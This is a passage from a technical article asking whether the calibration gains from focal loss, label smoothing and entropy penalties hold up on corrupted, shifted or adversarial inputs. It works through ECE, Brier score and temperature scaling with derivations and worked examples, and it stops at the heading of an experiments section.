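# Focal loss, label smoothing and entropy penalties: does the calibration they give survive perturbed inputs?

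## Calibration, the three training losses and the kinds of perturbation

A classifier assigns each input to one class from a fixed list, such as "positive" or "negative" for a film review. Most modern classifiers are neural networks, which output a confidence with each answer, a number between 0 and 1 that people read as the chance that the answer is right. A hospital might send every scan with low confidence to a doctor, and a self-driving car might rely more on its other sensors when its camera network has low confidence, but both arrangements work only if confidence matches the actual chance of being right. Focal loss, label smoothing and entropy penalties are three small changes to training that make a classifier less confident, which often brings its confidence closer to its accuracy on ordinary test data. Real inputs can be noisy, come from an unfamiliar source or be altered by an attacker,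 and the improvement may not survive under those conditions.

### From logits to confidence

The last layer of a classifier outputs one raw score per class, known as a logit. The softmax function turns the logits $z_1, \dots, z_K$ of $K$ classes into probabilities that add up to 1:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{e^{z_1} + \dots + e^{z_K}}$$

The predicted class is the one with the highest probability, and the confidence is that probability. For example, if three classes have logits 2, 1 and 0, softmax gives probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, so the network predicts the first class with 67% confidence. Doubling the logits to 4, 2 and 0 leaves the prediction unchanged but raises the confidence to 87%. Training can therefore change the confidence a great deal by changing the spread of the logits, without changing their order or the prediction.

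Softmax guarantees numbers that look like probabilities. It does not guarantee that they behave like probabilities, and calibration is the name for the property that they do. In the example that Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, use, 100 predictions that each have a confidence of 0.8 should include 80 correct ones. Written out, with $\hat{Y}$ for the predicted class, $Y$ for the true one and $\hat{P}$ for the confidence, perfect calibration means

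$$P(\hat{Y} = Y \mid \hat{P} = p) = p \quad \text{for every } p \text{ between 0 and 1.}$$

A model is overconfident when its confidence exceeds its accuracy, and underconfident in the opposite case. The probability in the definition is over a particular population of inputs, so a model is calibrated only with respect to that population. A model that is calibrated on clear photographs may be badly calibrated on foggy ones.

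### Measuring the gap

With finite data, few predictions share the same confidence, so researchers group predictions into bins of similar confidence and compare each bin's average confidence with its accuracy. A reliability diagram plots accuracy against confidence. A calibrated model's curve follows the diagonal, and an overconfident model's curve falls below it. The diagram does not show how many predictions each bin holds, so readers can give too much weight to a large gap that affects only a few predictions.

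Expected calibration error (ECE) puts the whole diagram into one number by weighting each bin's gap by the bin's share of the predictions:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

Here $n$ is the number of predictions and $B_m$ is the set of them in bin $m$. Suppose a model makes 100 predictions, 60 at a confidence of 0.95 and 40 at 0.70. It gets 54 of the 60 right, or 90%, so the gap between confidence and accuracy is 5 points. It gets 24 of the 40 right, or 60%, a gap of 10 points. The ECE is 0.6 × 0.05 + 0.4 × 0.10 = 0.07, or 7%.

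That figure depends on where the bins lie. If 32 of the 40 less confident predictions are right instead, their accuracy is 80%, the gap is still 10 points (in the other direction), and the ECE is still 7%. But if all 100 predictions go into a single bin, the average confidence is 85% and the accuracy is 86%, so the ECE is 1%, because overconfidence in one group cancels underconfidence in the other. Very fine bins inflate the ECE, because with few predictions per bin the measured accuracy varies by chance, and every chance deviation adds to the total. Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, showed that this upward bias is larger for less accurate models. In one family of image classifiers, changing only the number of bins could make the more accurate models look better or worse calibrated than the less accurate ones. Perturbing the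 inputs lowers accuracy, so it shifts this bias too.

ECE has two further limitations. It measures calibration only for the top answer, so the probabilities of all the other classes can be badly wrong without affecting it. A useless model can also have an ECE of zero. For example, if ten classes are equally common, a model that gives each one a probability of 10% for every image is right 10% of the time at 10% confidence.

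The Brier score detects that case. For each input, it sums the squared differences between the predicted probabilities and the truth (1 for the correct class, 0 for the rest), then averages over inputs, so lower is better. A prediction of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 scores 0.09 + 0.04 + 0.01 = 0.14 if the first class is correct, and 0.49 + 0.64 + 0.01 = 1.14 if the second is. The ten-class model that always gives 10% scores 0.90, which is close to useless. The Brier score needs no bins and counts every class, and a model gets the best expected score by reporting the true probabilities. However, it mixes calibration with accuracy, so a model can get a better Brier score than another by getting more answers right, even if its confidence is less trustworthy. A claim about calibration under perturbation therefore needs at least accuracy, ECE and Brier score.

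### Why cross-entropy produces overconfident networks

Cross-entropy, the standard training loss, is minus the logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct label. It reaches zero only when that probability is exactly 1, which softmax can approach but never reach with finite logits. So after a network classifies every training example correctly, training can still reduce the loss by pushing the logits further apart, as in the jump from 67% to 87% above. In *Calibrating Deep Neural Networks using Focal Loss*, Mukhoti, Kulharia and colleagues (2020) describe this as weight magnification, in which the optimiser enlarges the network's weights, the logits grow with them, and confidence rises on all predictions, right or wrong.

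Guo and colleagues trained a 110-layer image network on CIFAR-100, a standard set of small pictures in 100 classes. Late in training, its cross-entropy on the test pictures rose while its error rate on them fell from 29% to 27%. The network was classifying more accurately but assigning worse probabilities. Mukhoti and colleagues later found that, in a similar run, the rise in test loss came entirely from misclassified pictures, on which the network grew steadily more confident in its wrong answers.

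Given unlimited data, the model that minimises cross-entropy is perfectly calibrated, so miscalibration is not a flaw of the loss in principle. The usual explanation is overfitting, since a network with millions of weights can fit a finite training set completely. Mattei and Loureiro (2026), in *The Well-Tempered Classifier*, accept this explanation only in part, because large networks can overfit without losing accuracy on new data, and theoretical work on simpler models finds that calibration does not worsen steadily as models grow.

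Minderer and colleagues measured 180 image models in 2021 and found the best recent ones, notably vision transformers, well calibrated compared with the older networks that prompted concern in 2017. Gillis and Trappenberg (2026), in *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, likewise note that modern networks are often better calibrated without correction, and that overconfidence is not always the main fault. This matters for the three losses because lowering a model's confidence can improve its calibration only if the model was overconfident.

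### Temperature scaling

Temperature scaling is the simplest way to fix calibration, and it doesn't change training. It divides all the logits of a trained model by one number $T$, the temperature, before softmax. With $T = 2$, the logits 2, 1 and 0 become 1, 0.5 and 0, and the confidence drops from 67% to 51%. A $T$ below 1 raises the confidence instead. Dividing by a positive number never changes the order of the logits, so the predicted classes and the accuracy stay the same.

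To find $T$, an engineer freezes the network, runs it on labelled examples that it did not train on, and picks the $T$ that gives the lowest cross-entropy on them. Guo and colleagues report that the search takes a fraction of a second. Minimising cross-entropy a second time can correct the miscalibration that the first time produced because the second fit adjusts a single number on fresh data, which leaves almost no room for overfitting. Mattei and Loureiro prove that there is exactly one best $T$ as long as the model makes at least one mistake on the held-out examples. If it makes none, the best $T$ shrinks towards zero and confidence goes to 100%. This is a risk with a small held-out set, so they suggest forbidding any $T$ below 1.

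Guo and colleagues explicitly assume that the held-out examples and the inputs the model will later receive come from the same distribution. $T$ reflects how overconfident the model was on clean data. It stays fixed when the inputs change, so any further drop in confidence has to come from the logits. According to Gillis and Trappenberg, temperature scaling is an improvement only for familiar data, and a scaled model can still be confidently wrong on shifted data.

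### The three losses, and why they are cheap

Label smoothing takes a small share ε of the target probability from the correct label and spreads it equally over all labels. An entropy penalty adds a term of strength β to the loss that favours spread-out predictions over peaked ones. Focal loss multiplies each example's cross-entropy by a factor that shrinks as the predicted probability of the correct label rises, and an exponent γ controls how fast it shrinks.

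All three losses were introduced for purposes other than calibration. Label smoothing was already used to improve accuracy when Müller, Kornblith and Hinton (2019), in *When Does Label Smoothing Help?*, showed that it could also improve calibration. Pereyra, Tucker and colleagues (2017), in *Regularizing Neural Networks by Penalizing Confident Output Distributions*, borrowed the entropy penalty from reinforcement learning, where it encourages exploration, and tested it as a way to reduce errors. Focal loss was developed for data in which some classes are far rarer than others.

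Each of these losses changes only a line or two of the training code and needs no extra data or change to the network's design. Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025) note in *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?* that most deep learning frameworks include them as standard. The alternatives take more computation to train. An ensemble, which averages the outputs of several separately trained networks, multiplies the training computation by the number of networks. Methods that simulate an attack on every training example need several extra passes through the network for each one, and Pereyra and colleagues left one such method out of their comparison partly for that reason.

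Each loss has a strength (ε, β or γ) to choose, and nobody can tune it on a perturbation that has not happened yet. Roschewitz and colleagues therefore fixed the strengths of label smoothing and the entropy penalty in advance across all their datasets. Unlike temperature scaling, the losses are of no use for a finished model that cannot be retrained.

### Four tests that often share one name

Researchers use "out-of-distribution" for several different situations. Mukhoti and colleagues, for instance, used it both for images with added noise and for images of things that belonged to none of their classifier's classes. It helps to keep four tests separate, because the appropriate level of confidence differs in each.

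A corruption is an untargeted change that leaves the right answer the same, such as noise, blur, compression artefacts or, in text, typing errors. The best-known benchmark, ImageNet-C, applies such changes at five levels of severity to the test photographs of ImageNet, a large collection in 1,000 classes. Confidence should fall in step with accuracy, so if a classifier gets 78% of the sharp photographs right and 45% of the blurred ones, its average confidence should drop to about 45%. Because every picture keeps its label, this can be checked directly with ECE.

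Natural distribution shift occurs when a model is used on data gathered in a different place or by different means, rather than on artificially altered inputs. Examples are mammograms from a different scanner, tissue slides with a different stain, wildlife photographs from another region and, in the benchmark ImageNet-R, drawings and sculptures of objects that the model learned from photographs. Good calibration means the same thing here as it does under corruptions, but it can fail in more ways because the mix of classes often changes too, as when a disease is more common among one hospital's patients than another's. Roschewitz and colleagues warn that findings on synthetic corruptions may not carry over to realistic shifts, which is a reason to weigh the two kinds of evidence separately.

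Some inputs belong to none of a classifier's classes, such as a photograph of a house number given to a classifier trained only on ten kinds of animal and vehicle. Every prediction on such an input is wrong, so strict calibration would require zero confidence, but the highest of ten softmax probabilities is never below 10%. Researchers instead test whether confidence is lower on unfamiliar inputs than on familiar ones. The usual measure is AUROC, the probability that a score ranks a random unfamiliar input as stranger than a random familiar one, which is 50% for pure guessing. A loss that lowered confidence on every input without changing the inputs' order could correct an overconfident model's ECE and leave its AUROC unchanged.

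Adversarial inputs are altered on purpose, often too slightly for a person to notice. Random noise samples ordinary ways an image can be degraded, whereas an attacker searches for the most damaging change. Ideally, a model's confidence would fall sharply when an attack changed its answer and stay about the same when it did not. But an attacker can also target the confidence itself, raising it to 99% on a wrong answer or lowering it to 50% on a right one, so a figure for adversarial calibration means little without a description of the attack. Although the A in ImageNet-A stands for "adversarial", the dataset consists of unaltered photographs selected because a standard network got them wrong, so it belongs with the natural shifts.

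Confusing a calibration test with a test of detecting unfamiliar inputs can reverse the conclusion about a classifier. Suppose a classifier labels slightly blurred pictures as cats with 80% confidence and is right 80% of the time. It is perfectly calibrated on these pictures, but the same confidence would count against it in a test where it is supposed to flag them as unfamiliar.

### Raw confidence and the temperature-scaled rival

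Each of the three losses should be compared with the same network trained on the same data with plain cross-entropy. Comparing the two networks as they come out of training tells an engineer what to expect without any further step. However, this comparison favours the losses, because temperature scaling, which divides the logits by a single number $T$, could have removed part of the baseline's overconfidence. Temperature scaling takes almost no compute, so a loss that beats only an unscaled baseline has not shown much. The baseline's $T$ has to be fitted on clean held-out data, since nobody has labelled examples of the fog or attacks that the network will meet in the future. Combining temperature scaling with one of the losses does not necessarily improve calibration further. In *Calibration of Pre-trained Transformers (2020)*, a study of text classifiers, temperature scaling made many of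 the label-smoothed models worse.

For each loss and each kind of perturbation, we therefore ask two questions. Is the model's raw confidence better calibrated on the perturbed inputs than the cross-entropy model's? Is it still better calibrated after the cross-entropy model has been temperature-scaled on clean data?

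## What the mathematics says each loss does to confidence

Two labels are enough to show most of what the three losses do. Softmax then depends only on the gap $s$ between the correct label's logit and the wrong label's, and it gives the correct label probability $p = 1/(1+e^{-s})$. A gap of 0 gives 50%, 3 gives about 95%, and 10 gives about 99.995%. Under cross-entropy, widening the gap lowers the loss at a rate of $1-p$ per unit of gap, which shrinks as $p$ nears 1 but never reaches zero. Label smoothing and the entropy penalty add an opposing term that stops the gap at a finite value. Under focal loss the gap has no finite limit, but the rate shrinks so fast that the gap almost stops growing.

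### Label smoothing

Plain cross-entropy compares the network's probabilities with a "one-hot" target, which is 1 for the correct label and 0 for the rest. Label smoothing replaces it with a softer target. If $y_k$ is 1 for the correct label and 0 otherwise, the new target for label $k$ out of $K$ is

$$q_k = (1-\varepsilon)\,y_k + \frac{\varepsilon}{K}.$$

With ten labels and ε = 0.1, the correct label's target is 0.91 and each of the other nine gets 0.01. The loss is then $-\sum_k q_k \log p_k$. Putting in the formula for $q_k$ and splitting the sum gives

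$$-\sum_k q_k \log p_k = (1-\varepsilon)\,\bigl(-\log p_y\bigr) + \varepsilon\,\Bigl(-\frac{1}{K}\sum_k \log p_k\Bigr),$$

where $p_y$ is the probability of the correct label. Han, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Selective Learning*, use this form to compare label smoothing with the other losses. The first part is ordinary cross-entropy with weight 1 − ε. The second is the cross-entropy to the uniform distribution, which is lowest when all labels are equally likely.

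Cross-entropy against a fixed target is lowest when the predicted probabilities equal the target. With label smoothing, the training loss is therefore lowest at a confidence of $1 - \varepsilon + \varepsilon/K$, where $\varepsilon$ is the smoothing strength and $K$ is the number of labels. At that point, the gap between the correct logit and each of the others is the logarithm of the ratio of their targets. For $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the confidence and gap are 0.95 and log(0.95/0.05) ≈ 2.9 with two labels, 0.91 and 4.5 with ten, and 0.9001 and 9.1 with a thousand. If the gap grows larger than this, training on the loss shrinks it. With two labels, the negative gradient with respect to the gap is $0.95 - p$, where $p$ is the confidence in the correct label. At $p = 0.99$ it is −0.04, which is four times as large as cross-entropy's 0.01 and has the opposite sign.

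Papers use two conventions for ε. The formula above spreads ε over all $K$ labels, including the correct one. Mukhoti and colleagues spread it over only the $K-1$ wrong labels, which leaves 1 − ε on the correct one. The difference is negligible with a thousand labels, but with two labels and ε = 0.1, the loss is lowest at a confidence of 0.95 under the first convention and 0.90 under the second. For sentiment classifiers and other tasks with few labels, a reported ε therefore can't be interpreted without knowing the convention.

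### The entropy penalty

Entropy measures how spread out a set of probabilities is. It is $H(p) = -\sum_k p_k \log p_k$, which is 0 when one label has all the probability and $\log K$ when every label has the same. Pereyra and colleagues subtract it from cross-entropy with strength β:

$$L = -\log p_y - \beta\,H(p).$$

The gradient of the entropy with respect to logit $i$ is

$$\frac{\partial H}{\partial z_i} = p_i\,\bigl(-\log p_i - H(p)\bigr).$$

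The quantity $-\log p_i$ is larger for less probable labels, and its average under $p$ is the entropy $H(p)$. The entropy penalty raises the logits of labels whose $-\log p_i$ exceeds $H(p)$ and lowers the others. But the correction is multiplied by $p_i$, so it barely raises the logit of a label whose probability is already close to zero.

With two labels the whole calculation fits in a line. The entropy changes with the gap at a rate of $-s\,p(1-p)$, so the push that widens the gap is

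$$(1-p)\,(1 - \beta s p).$$

The factor $1-p$ is the push from cross-entropy alone, and the entropy penalty removes a share $\beta s p$ of it. The push reaches zero when $sp = 1/\beta$. With β = 0.1, the penalty removes about half the push at a gap of 5 and all of it at a gap of about 10, where confidence is about 0.99995. The condition for zero push is the same for any number of labels, if $s$ is the gap to each wrong label.

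Label smoothing with ε = 0.1 stopped the gap at 2.9 and the confidence at 0.95. The entropy penalty would need a β of about 0.36 to stop them at the same values. A study that compares ε = 0.1 with β = 0.1 therefore compares a clear limit on confidence with almost no limit, at least for inputs whose label is never in doubt.

Let $p$ be the model's predicted distribution over $K$ labels and $u$ the uniform distribution. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one distribution is from another, and is zero only when they are identical. Up to a constant and an overall scale, label smoothing adds $\text{KL}(u\,\|\,p)$ to cross-entropy with weight ε/(1 − ε), which is 0.11 for ε = 0.1. The entropy penalty adds $\text{KL}(p\,\|\,u)$ with weight β, also up to a constant. Pereyra and colleagues point out that the two differ only in the direction of the divergence, but the direction has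 a large effect because $\text{KL}(u\,\|\,p)$ grows without limit as the probability of any label falls to zero, while $\text{KL}(p\,\|\,u)$ can never exceed $\log K$. With two labels and a gap of 10 between their logits, $\text{KL}(u\,\|\,p)$ is 4.3 and $\text{KL}(p\,\|\,u)$ is 0.69.

Meister and colleagues place both penalties in one family in *Generalized Entropy Regularization* (2020). A number α between 0 and 1 picks the member:

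$$D_\alpha = \frac{H\bigl((1-\alpha)u + \alpha p\bigr) - (1-\alpha)H(u) - \alpha H(p)}{\alpha(1-\alpha)}.$$

As α approaches 0, this becomes $\text{KL}(p\,\|\,u)$, the entropy penalty, and as α approaches 1, it becomes $\text{KL}(u\,\|\,p)$, label smoothing. At a gap of 10 with two labels, the member with α = 0.5 has a value of 0.86, much closer to the entropy penalty's value than to label smoothing's. Every member except label smoothing stays finite however small a label's probability becomes.

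Pereyra and colleagues found that the best β varied much more between tasks than the best ε. Across five tasks, the best ε was 0.1 four times and 0.2 once. The best β was 0.1 on the small photographs of CIFAR-10, 1.0 on handwritten digits and on speech, 2.0 on language modelling and 2.5 on translation. They chose these values for accuracy or its equivalent, not for calibration. On the ten handwritten digits, by the condition above, the training loss with β = 1.0 is lowest at a confidence of about 0.48, but the network misread only 1.17% of the test digits. A network that had reached that minimum would be badly underconfident, so the β that gives the fewest errors can be a poor choice for anyone who needs to use the confidence.

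### The focal loss bound

Focal loss multiplies the cross-entropy of each example by $(1-p)^\gamma$, where $p$ is the probability of the correct label:

$$L_f = -(1-p)^\gamma \log p.$$

At γ = 0 this is plain cross-entropy. Mukhoti and colleagues explain its effect on confidence by relating it to the entropy penalty. Their proof uses a general version of the loss that allows a soft target $q$:

$$L_f = -\sum_k (1-p_k)^\gamma\, q_k \log p_k.$$

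Bernoulli's inequality says that $(1-p_k)^\gamma \ge 1 - \gamma p_k$ whenever γ is at least 1. Since $-\log p_k$ is never negative, replacing the factor with the smaller one can only lower the sum:

$$L_f \ge -\sum_k q_k \log p_k + \gamma \sum_k q_k\, p_k \log p_k.$$

Every term $p_k \log p_k$ is zero or negative and every $q_k$ is at most 1, so dropping the $q_k$ from the last sum can only lower it further. What remains there is $-\gamma H(p)$. The first sum is the cross-entropy, which equals $\text{KL}(q\,\|\,p) + H(q)$ and so is at least $\text{KL}(q\,\|\,p)$. Therefore

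$$L_f \ge \text{KL}(q\,\|\,p) - \gamma H(p).$$

The right-hand side is an entropy-penalised loss with β = γ, so the bound relates focal loss to the entropy penalty. It does not determine where the confidence will settle, because a lower bound can have its minimum at a different confidence from the loss itself. Many later papers cite the bound as the reason why focal loss calibrates, but it is weaker evidence for this than it looks. With two labels, a one-hot target and γ = 3, the bound is lowest at a confidence of about 0.63, where its value is −1.5. Focal loss is 0.02 at that point and keeps falling until the confidence is 1. Mukhoti and colleagues themselves note that with one-hot targets the minimum of focal loss is still at full confidence.

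### The gradient factor

The gradient explains more. Differentiating $L_f$ with respect to $p$ by the product rule gives

$$\frac{dL_f}{dp} = -\frac{1}{p}\Bigl[(1-p)^\gamma - \gamma p(1-p)^{\gamma-1}\log p\Bigr].$$

The factor $-1/p$ is the derivative of cross-entropy. The network's weights affect both losses only through $p$, so for any single example the gradient of focal loss is the gradient of cross-entropy multiplied by

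$$g(p,\gamma) = (1-p)^\gamma - \gamma p(1-p)^{\gamma-1}\log p.$$

For γ = 3, the factor is 1.29 at $p$ = 0.1, almost exactly 1 at 0.25, 0.38 at 0.5, 0.004 at 0.9 and four millionths at 0.99. So focal loss trains harder than cross-entropy on examples that the network gets badly wrong, and almost stops training on those it already gets right with 90% confidence. Unlike label smoothing, focal loss never pulls the gap back. The gap keeps growing, but too slowly to get far before training ends, so the confidence of a focal-loss network depends on how long and how fast it trained, as well as on γ.

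Mukhoti and colleagues looked for this effect by tracking the size of the last layer's weights in 50-layer image networks trained on CIFAR-10 with cross-entropy and with focal loss. Early on, the focal-loss networks had the larger weights, as expected when the factor is above 1. The order reversed between epochs 150 and 250, about when the cross-entropy network was becoming miscalibrated. They also trained a two-weight classifier on artificial data with 10% of the labels flipped. Both losses produced the same boundary between the classes, but the cross-entropy version made nearly all of its mistakes with more than 90% confidence, and the focal version was much less confident in them.

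A larger γ makes the factor fall faster, but if γ is too large, training can stall while the network is still undecided. At γ = 7 the factor is already 0.05 at $p$ = 0.5. Mukhoti and colleagues therefore let γ depend on the example, with γ = 5 while the correct label's probability is below 0.2 and γ = 3 otherwise. They chose the switch from the $p$ at which the factor crosses 1, which is about 0.2 for γ = 5 and about 0.25 for γ = 3. At $p$ = 0.1 the schedule gives a factor of 1.35 instead of 1.29, so it differs only a little from a constant γ of 3, and only on badly fitted examples.

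### Why focal loss does not report true probabilities

A loss is proper if a model gets the lowest expected loss by reporting the true probabilities. Cross-entropy is proper, but *On Focal Loss for Class-Posterior Probability Estimation* (Charoenphakdee, Vongkulbhisal and colleagues, 2020) proved that focal loss is not proper for any γ above 0.

With two labels the proof is short. Suppose that inputs of a certain kind have the first label with true probability η, and the network reports $p$. The expected focal loss is

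$$-\eta(1-p)^\gamma \log p - (1-\eta)\,p^\gamma \log(1-p).$$

At the minimum the pushes from the two labels cancel, which gives $\eta\,g(p,\gamma)/p = (1-\eta)\,g(1-p,\gamma)/(1-p)$. Solving for η,

$$\eta = \frac{h(p)}{h(p) + h(1-p)}, \qquad h(v) = \frac{v}{g(v,\gamma)}.$$

At γ = 0, the factor $g$ is 1 and η equals $p$. For γ = 3 and $p$ = 0.70, $g(0.70)$ is 0.094 and $g(0.30)$ is 0.874. This makes $h(0.70)$ 7.41 and $h(0.30)$ 0.343, so η is 7.41/(7.41 + 0.343), or about 0.956. A network that minimises this loss therefore assigns a probability of 70% to an outcome that occurs about 96% of the time.

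The other two losses are not proper either. Label smoothing's best output is (1 − ε)η + ε/$K$, which shrinks η linearly towards the uniform distribution. With two labels, the best output under the entropy penalty solves $p + \beta s p(1-p) = \eta$. The table gives each loss's best output with two labels.

| Loss | True probability 0.80 | True probability 0.956 | Label certain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 0.80 | 0.956 | 1 |
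| Label smoothing, ε = 0.1 over both labels | 0.77 | 0.91 | 0.95 |
| Entropy penalty, β = 0.1 | 0.78 | 0.94 | 0.99995 |
| Focal loss, γ = 3 | 0.59 | 0.70 | 1 |

The last column describes a network that can memorise every training example. The others describe one trained on similar inputs with different labels, so its predictions have to be a compromise between them. Focal loss does not change the optimum in the first case but changes it drastically in the second. The entropy penalty at β = 0.1 also matters much more where the labels are uncertain, but its effect there is smaller than that of focal loss.

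With more than two labels, Charoenphakdee and colleagues proved that the ideal focal-loss output is always underconfident when its top probability is above 0.5, but can be overconfident when its top probability is very low. For γ = 3, overconfidence occurs below about 0.09, and underconfidence is certain from about 0.25 upwards. Top probabilities below 0.09 can occur with hundreds of labels, and heavy corruption makes them more common. The overconfidence is small, though. With a thousand labels, an output of 0.05 with the rest spread evenly corresponds to a true probability of 0.041.

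The formula for η extends to any number of labels by dividing each label's $h(p_k)$ by the sum of $h$ over all labels. Charoenphakdee and colleagues proved that this map recovers the true probabilities from a perfect minimiser of focal loss and never changes which label has the highest probability. The map depends only on γ, so it has no parameters to fit.

If networks minimised focal loss perfectly, everyone who trains with it should apply the map afterwards. But when Charoenphakdee and colleagues tried the map on image networks, it often improved calibration on a large dataset of house-number photographs and worsened it on CIFAR-10 with plain training. They suspected overfitting, and the rest of their experiments fit that explanation. The map became less useful as they made the networks deeper or cut the training data to a tenth. The best γ on CIFAR-10 was 0 (plain cross-entropy) for an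 8-layer network, 1 for 20 layers, 2 for 110 layers, and 3 for 110 layers trained on a tenth of the data. Networks that overfit more needed more underconfidence to offset it. In additional experiments, cross-entropy did better than focal loss on most of 30 datasets.

### How close focal loss comes to temperature scaling

Komisarenko and Kull (2024), in *Improving Calibration by Relating Focal Loss, Temperature Scaling, and Properness*, derived the same map by splitting focal loss into a proper loss and a fixed transformation that raises confidence. Training with focal loss is therefore the same as training a network with a proper loss and an extra final layer that applies the map, then removing that layer before using the network, which lowers its confidence.

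With two labels, the map is almost exactly temperature scaling with a temperature below 1. For any γ, it lies between temperature scaling with $T = 1/(\gamma+1)$ and with $T = 1/(\gamma + 1 - \tfrac{1}{2}\log(\gamma+1))$. For γ = 3, these temperatures are 0.25 and 0.30. Komisarenko and Kull fitted the line $1/T \approx 0.95\gamma + 0.85$, which gives T = 0.27 for γ = 3, and reported a largest difference below 0.001 between the map and the closest temperature scaling. Dividing the logit gap of the 70% prediction by 0.27 gives 95.8%, compared with 95.6% from the exact map. The outputs of a two-label network trained with γ = 3 therefore resemble those of a cross-entropy network whose logits have been divided by nearly 4.

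The match gets worse with more labels. With three, the fitted line is $1/T \approx 0.64\gamma + 0.91$, and the error grows with γ, up to 8 percentage points of probability at γ = 9. With four, the slope is smaller again and the error is similar. So a single temperature cannot undo focal loss exactly. In a small artificial problem with three labels and known true probabilities, Charoenphakdee and colleagues found that temperature scaling brought a focal-loss network closer to those probabilities but left a large gap, which the map closed almost completely.

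Komisarenko and Kull use the comparison to explain why networks trained with focal loss usually need little correction afterwards. Cross-entropy networks typically need a temperature of 2 to 2.5 on held-out data. At common values of γ, the map is close to a temperature of 0.4 to 0.5, and the product of the two temperatures is about 1, which means no correction. This explanation depends on the assumption that a focal-loss network overfits about as much as a cross-entropy network, which the algebra does not guarantee. If the assumption holds, focal loss calibrates because it happens to lower confidence by about as much as image networks are usually overconfident on clean data.

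Kimura and Naganuma (2024), in *Geometric Insights into Focal Loss*, offer a different explanation, arguing that focal loss reduces the curvature of the loss surface, which describes how sharply the loss rises when the network's weights move away from their trained values. In their experiments on CIFAR-100, a measure of curvature on held-out images fell steadily as γ grew, for several kinds of network. Calibration error, however, was lowest at γ of about 3 or 4 for most networks and about 10 for a vision transformer, and it rose again beyond that. Adding a direct penalty on curvature to cross-entropy also lowered the calibration error of a small network. Kimura and Naganuma state the link between curvature and calibration as a conjecture, and the rise at high γ suggests that lower curvature does not always improve calibration. The result also does not establish robustness to perturbed inputs,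 because the curvature concerns small changes to the weights, whereas blurring a photograph changes the input.

### What follows for perturbed inputs

Each of these losses is calculated from the training labels, the network's outputs on training inputs and one strength setting. None of them uses perturbed inputs, so none depends on how far accuracy will drop when, for example, the camera lens gets dirty. Han and colleagues argue that even on ordinary data, label smoothing, focal loss and the entropy penalty regularise every example equally, however hard it is, so a network can end up underconfident on easy inputs and overconfident on hard ones. This is not quite true of focal loss, whose factor varies with the example, but in the opposite direction from the one they want. Focal loss pushes hardest on the examples that the network fits worst, while their method stops trying to fit those examples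 and trains the network to be unsure of them. They hope that hard training examples resemble the hard inputs that will come later, which is also an assumption about the perturbation.

The theory therefore predicts a general lowering of confidence, which can look like robustness. Suppose a plain cross-entropy network is overconfident by $\delta$ points on some set of inputs, and another loss lowers average confidence there by $d$ points without changing accuracy. The gap between confidence and accuracy goes from $\delta$ to $|\delta - d|$, so it shrinks whenever $d$ is less than $2\delta$. Overconfidence usually grows as inputs get worse, so a reduction that is too large for clean data can be about right, or still too small, for corrupted data.

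In an invented example, model A, trained with cross-entropy, is 95% accurate on clean images with 99% average confidence. On corrupted images its accuracy drops to 70% and its confidence only to 88%. Model B, trained with one of the three losses, has the same accuracies, but its average confidence is 91% on clean images and 78% on corrupted ones. On clean images A is 4 points overconfident and B is 4 points underconfident, so B is no better calibrated. On corrupted images A is overconfident by 18 points and B by 8. A paper could fairly claim from these figures that the loss more than halves the calibration gap under corruption, but B need not have learned anything about corruption to get this result. Its average confidence is lower than A's on both sets, by 8 points on clean images and 10 on corrupted ones.

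Temperature scaling on clean data gives A most of the same benefit. For simplicity, suppose there are two labels and all predictions within each set of images have the same confidence. A's logit gap is then 4.6 on clean images and 2.0 on corrupted ones. A temperature of 1.56 brings its clean confidence down to 95%, and dividing the corrupted gap by the same temperature gives a confidence of 78%.

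| Invented model | Clean confidence (accuracy 95%) | Clean gap | Corrupted confidence (accuracy 70%) | Corrupted gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, cross-entropy | 99% | 4 points over | 88% | 18 points over |
| B, one of the three losses | 91% | 4 points under | 78% | 8 points over |
| A, temperature 1.56 fitted on clean images | 95% | none | 78% | 8 points over |

Scaled A matches B on corrupted images and beats it on clean ones. In this example, the loss improves on the raw baseline but not on the scaled one.

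For a network already close to calibrated on clean images, such as the vision transformers that Minderer and colleagues measured, $\delta$ is near zero. By the same reasoning, lowering its confidence helps under perturbation only if perturbation makes it overconfident by more than half the reduction. If the overconfidence is smaller than that, the losses should do harm.

A loss applied throughout training can also change the features a network learns, which these formulas do not cover. This can change how much the logits shrink when an input is damaged, which a temperature fitted afterwards cannot do. With such a change, the network's confidence would follow its accuracy more closely as the damage gets worse. In the invented example, accuracy falls by 25 points, while confidence falls by 11 for A, 13 for B and 17 for scaled A, so B shows no sign of such a change. Experiments are needed to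 find out whether real networks do.

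## Experiments on clean test data, with and without recalibration afterwards

On ordinary test data, networks trained with label smoothing or focal loss usually have a lower calibration error than networks trained with plain cross-entropy. Fitting a temperature to the cross-entropy network usually brings its error below theirs. When all the networks get a fitted temperature, label smoothing tends to have a higher error than cross-entropy, and researchers disagree about how focal loss compares.

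### Label smoothing and a scaled baseline

Müller and colleagues compared the two remedies in 2019 on CIFAR-100, ImageNet and English-to-German translation. For translation, they measured the confidence of each predicted next word, given a correct translation up to that point. The table gives ECE in percentage points.

| Task | Cross-entropy | Cross-entropy, scaled | Label smoothing, unscaled |
|---|---|---|---|
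| CIFAR-100 | 15.0 | 2.1 (T = 1.9) | 2.4 (ε = 0.05) |
| ImageNet | 7.1 | 2.2 (T = 1.4) | 3.5 (ε = 0.1) |
| Translation | 5.6 | 1.8 (T = 1.13) | 1.9 (ε = 0.1) |

Label smoothing removed most of the calibration error on two tasks and half of it on ImageNet, where ε had not been tuned extensively. Temperature scaling removed slightly more on all three. Label smoothing is still useful when there are no labelled examples to spare for fitting a temperature.

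The translation experiment also showed that a low ECE does not guarantee a low cross-entropy. The smoothed model translated better than the model trained with cross-entropy, but its cross-entropy on held-out text was worse at every temperature tested. Changing the smoothed model's temperature made both its calibration and its translations worse.

### Focal loss in eleven settings

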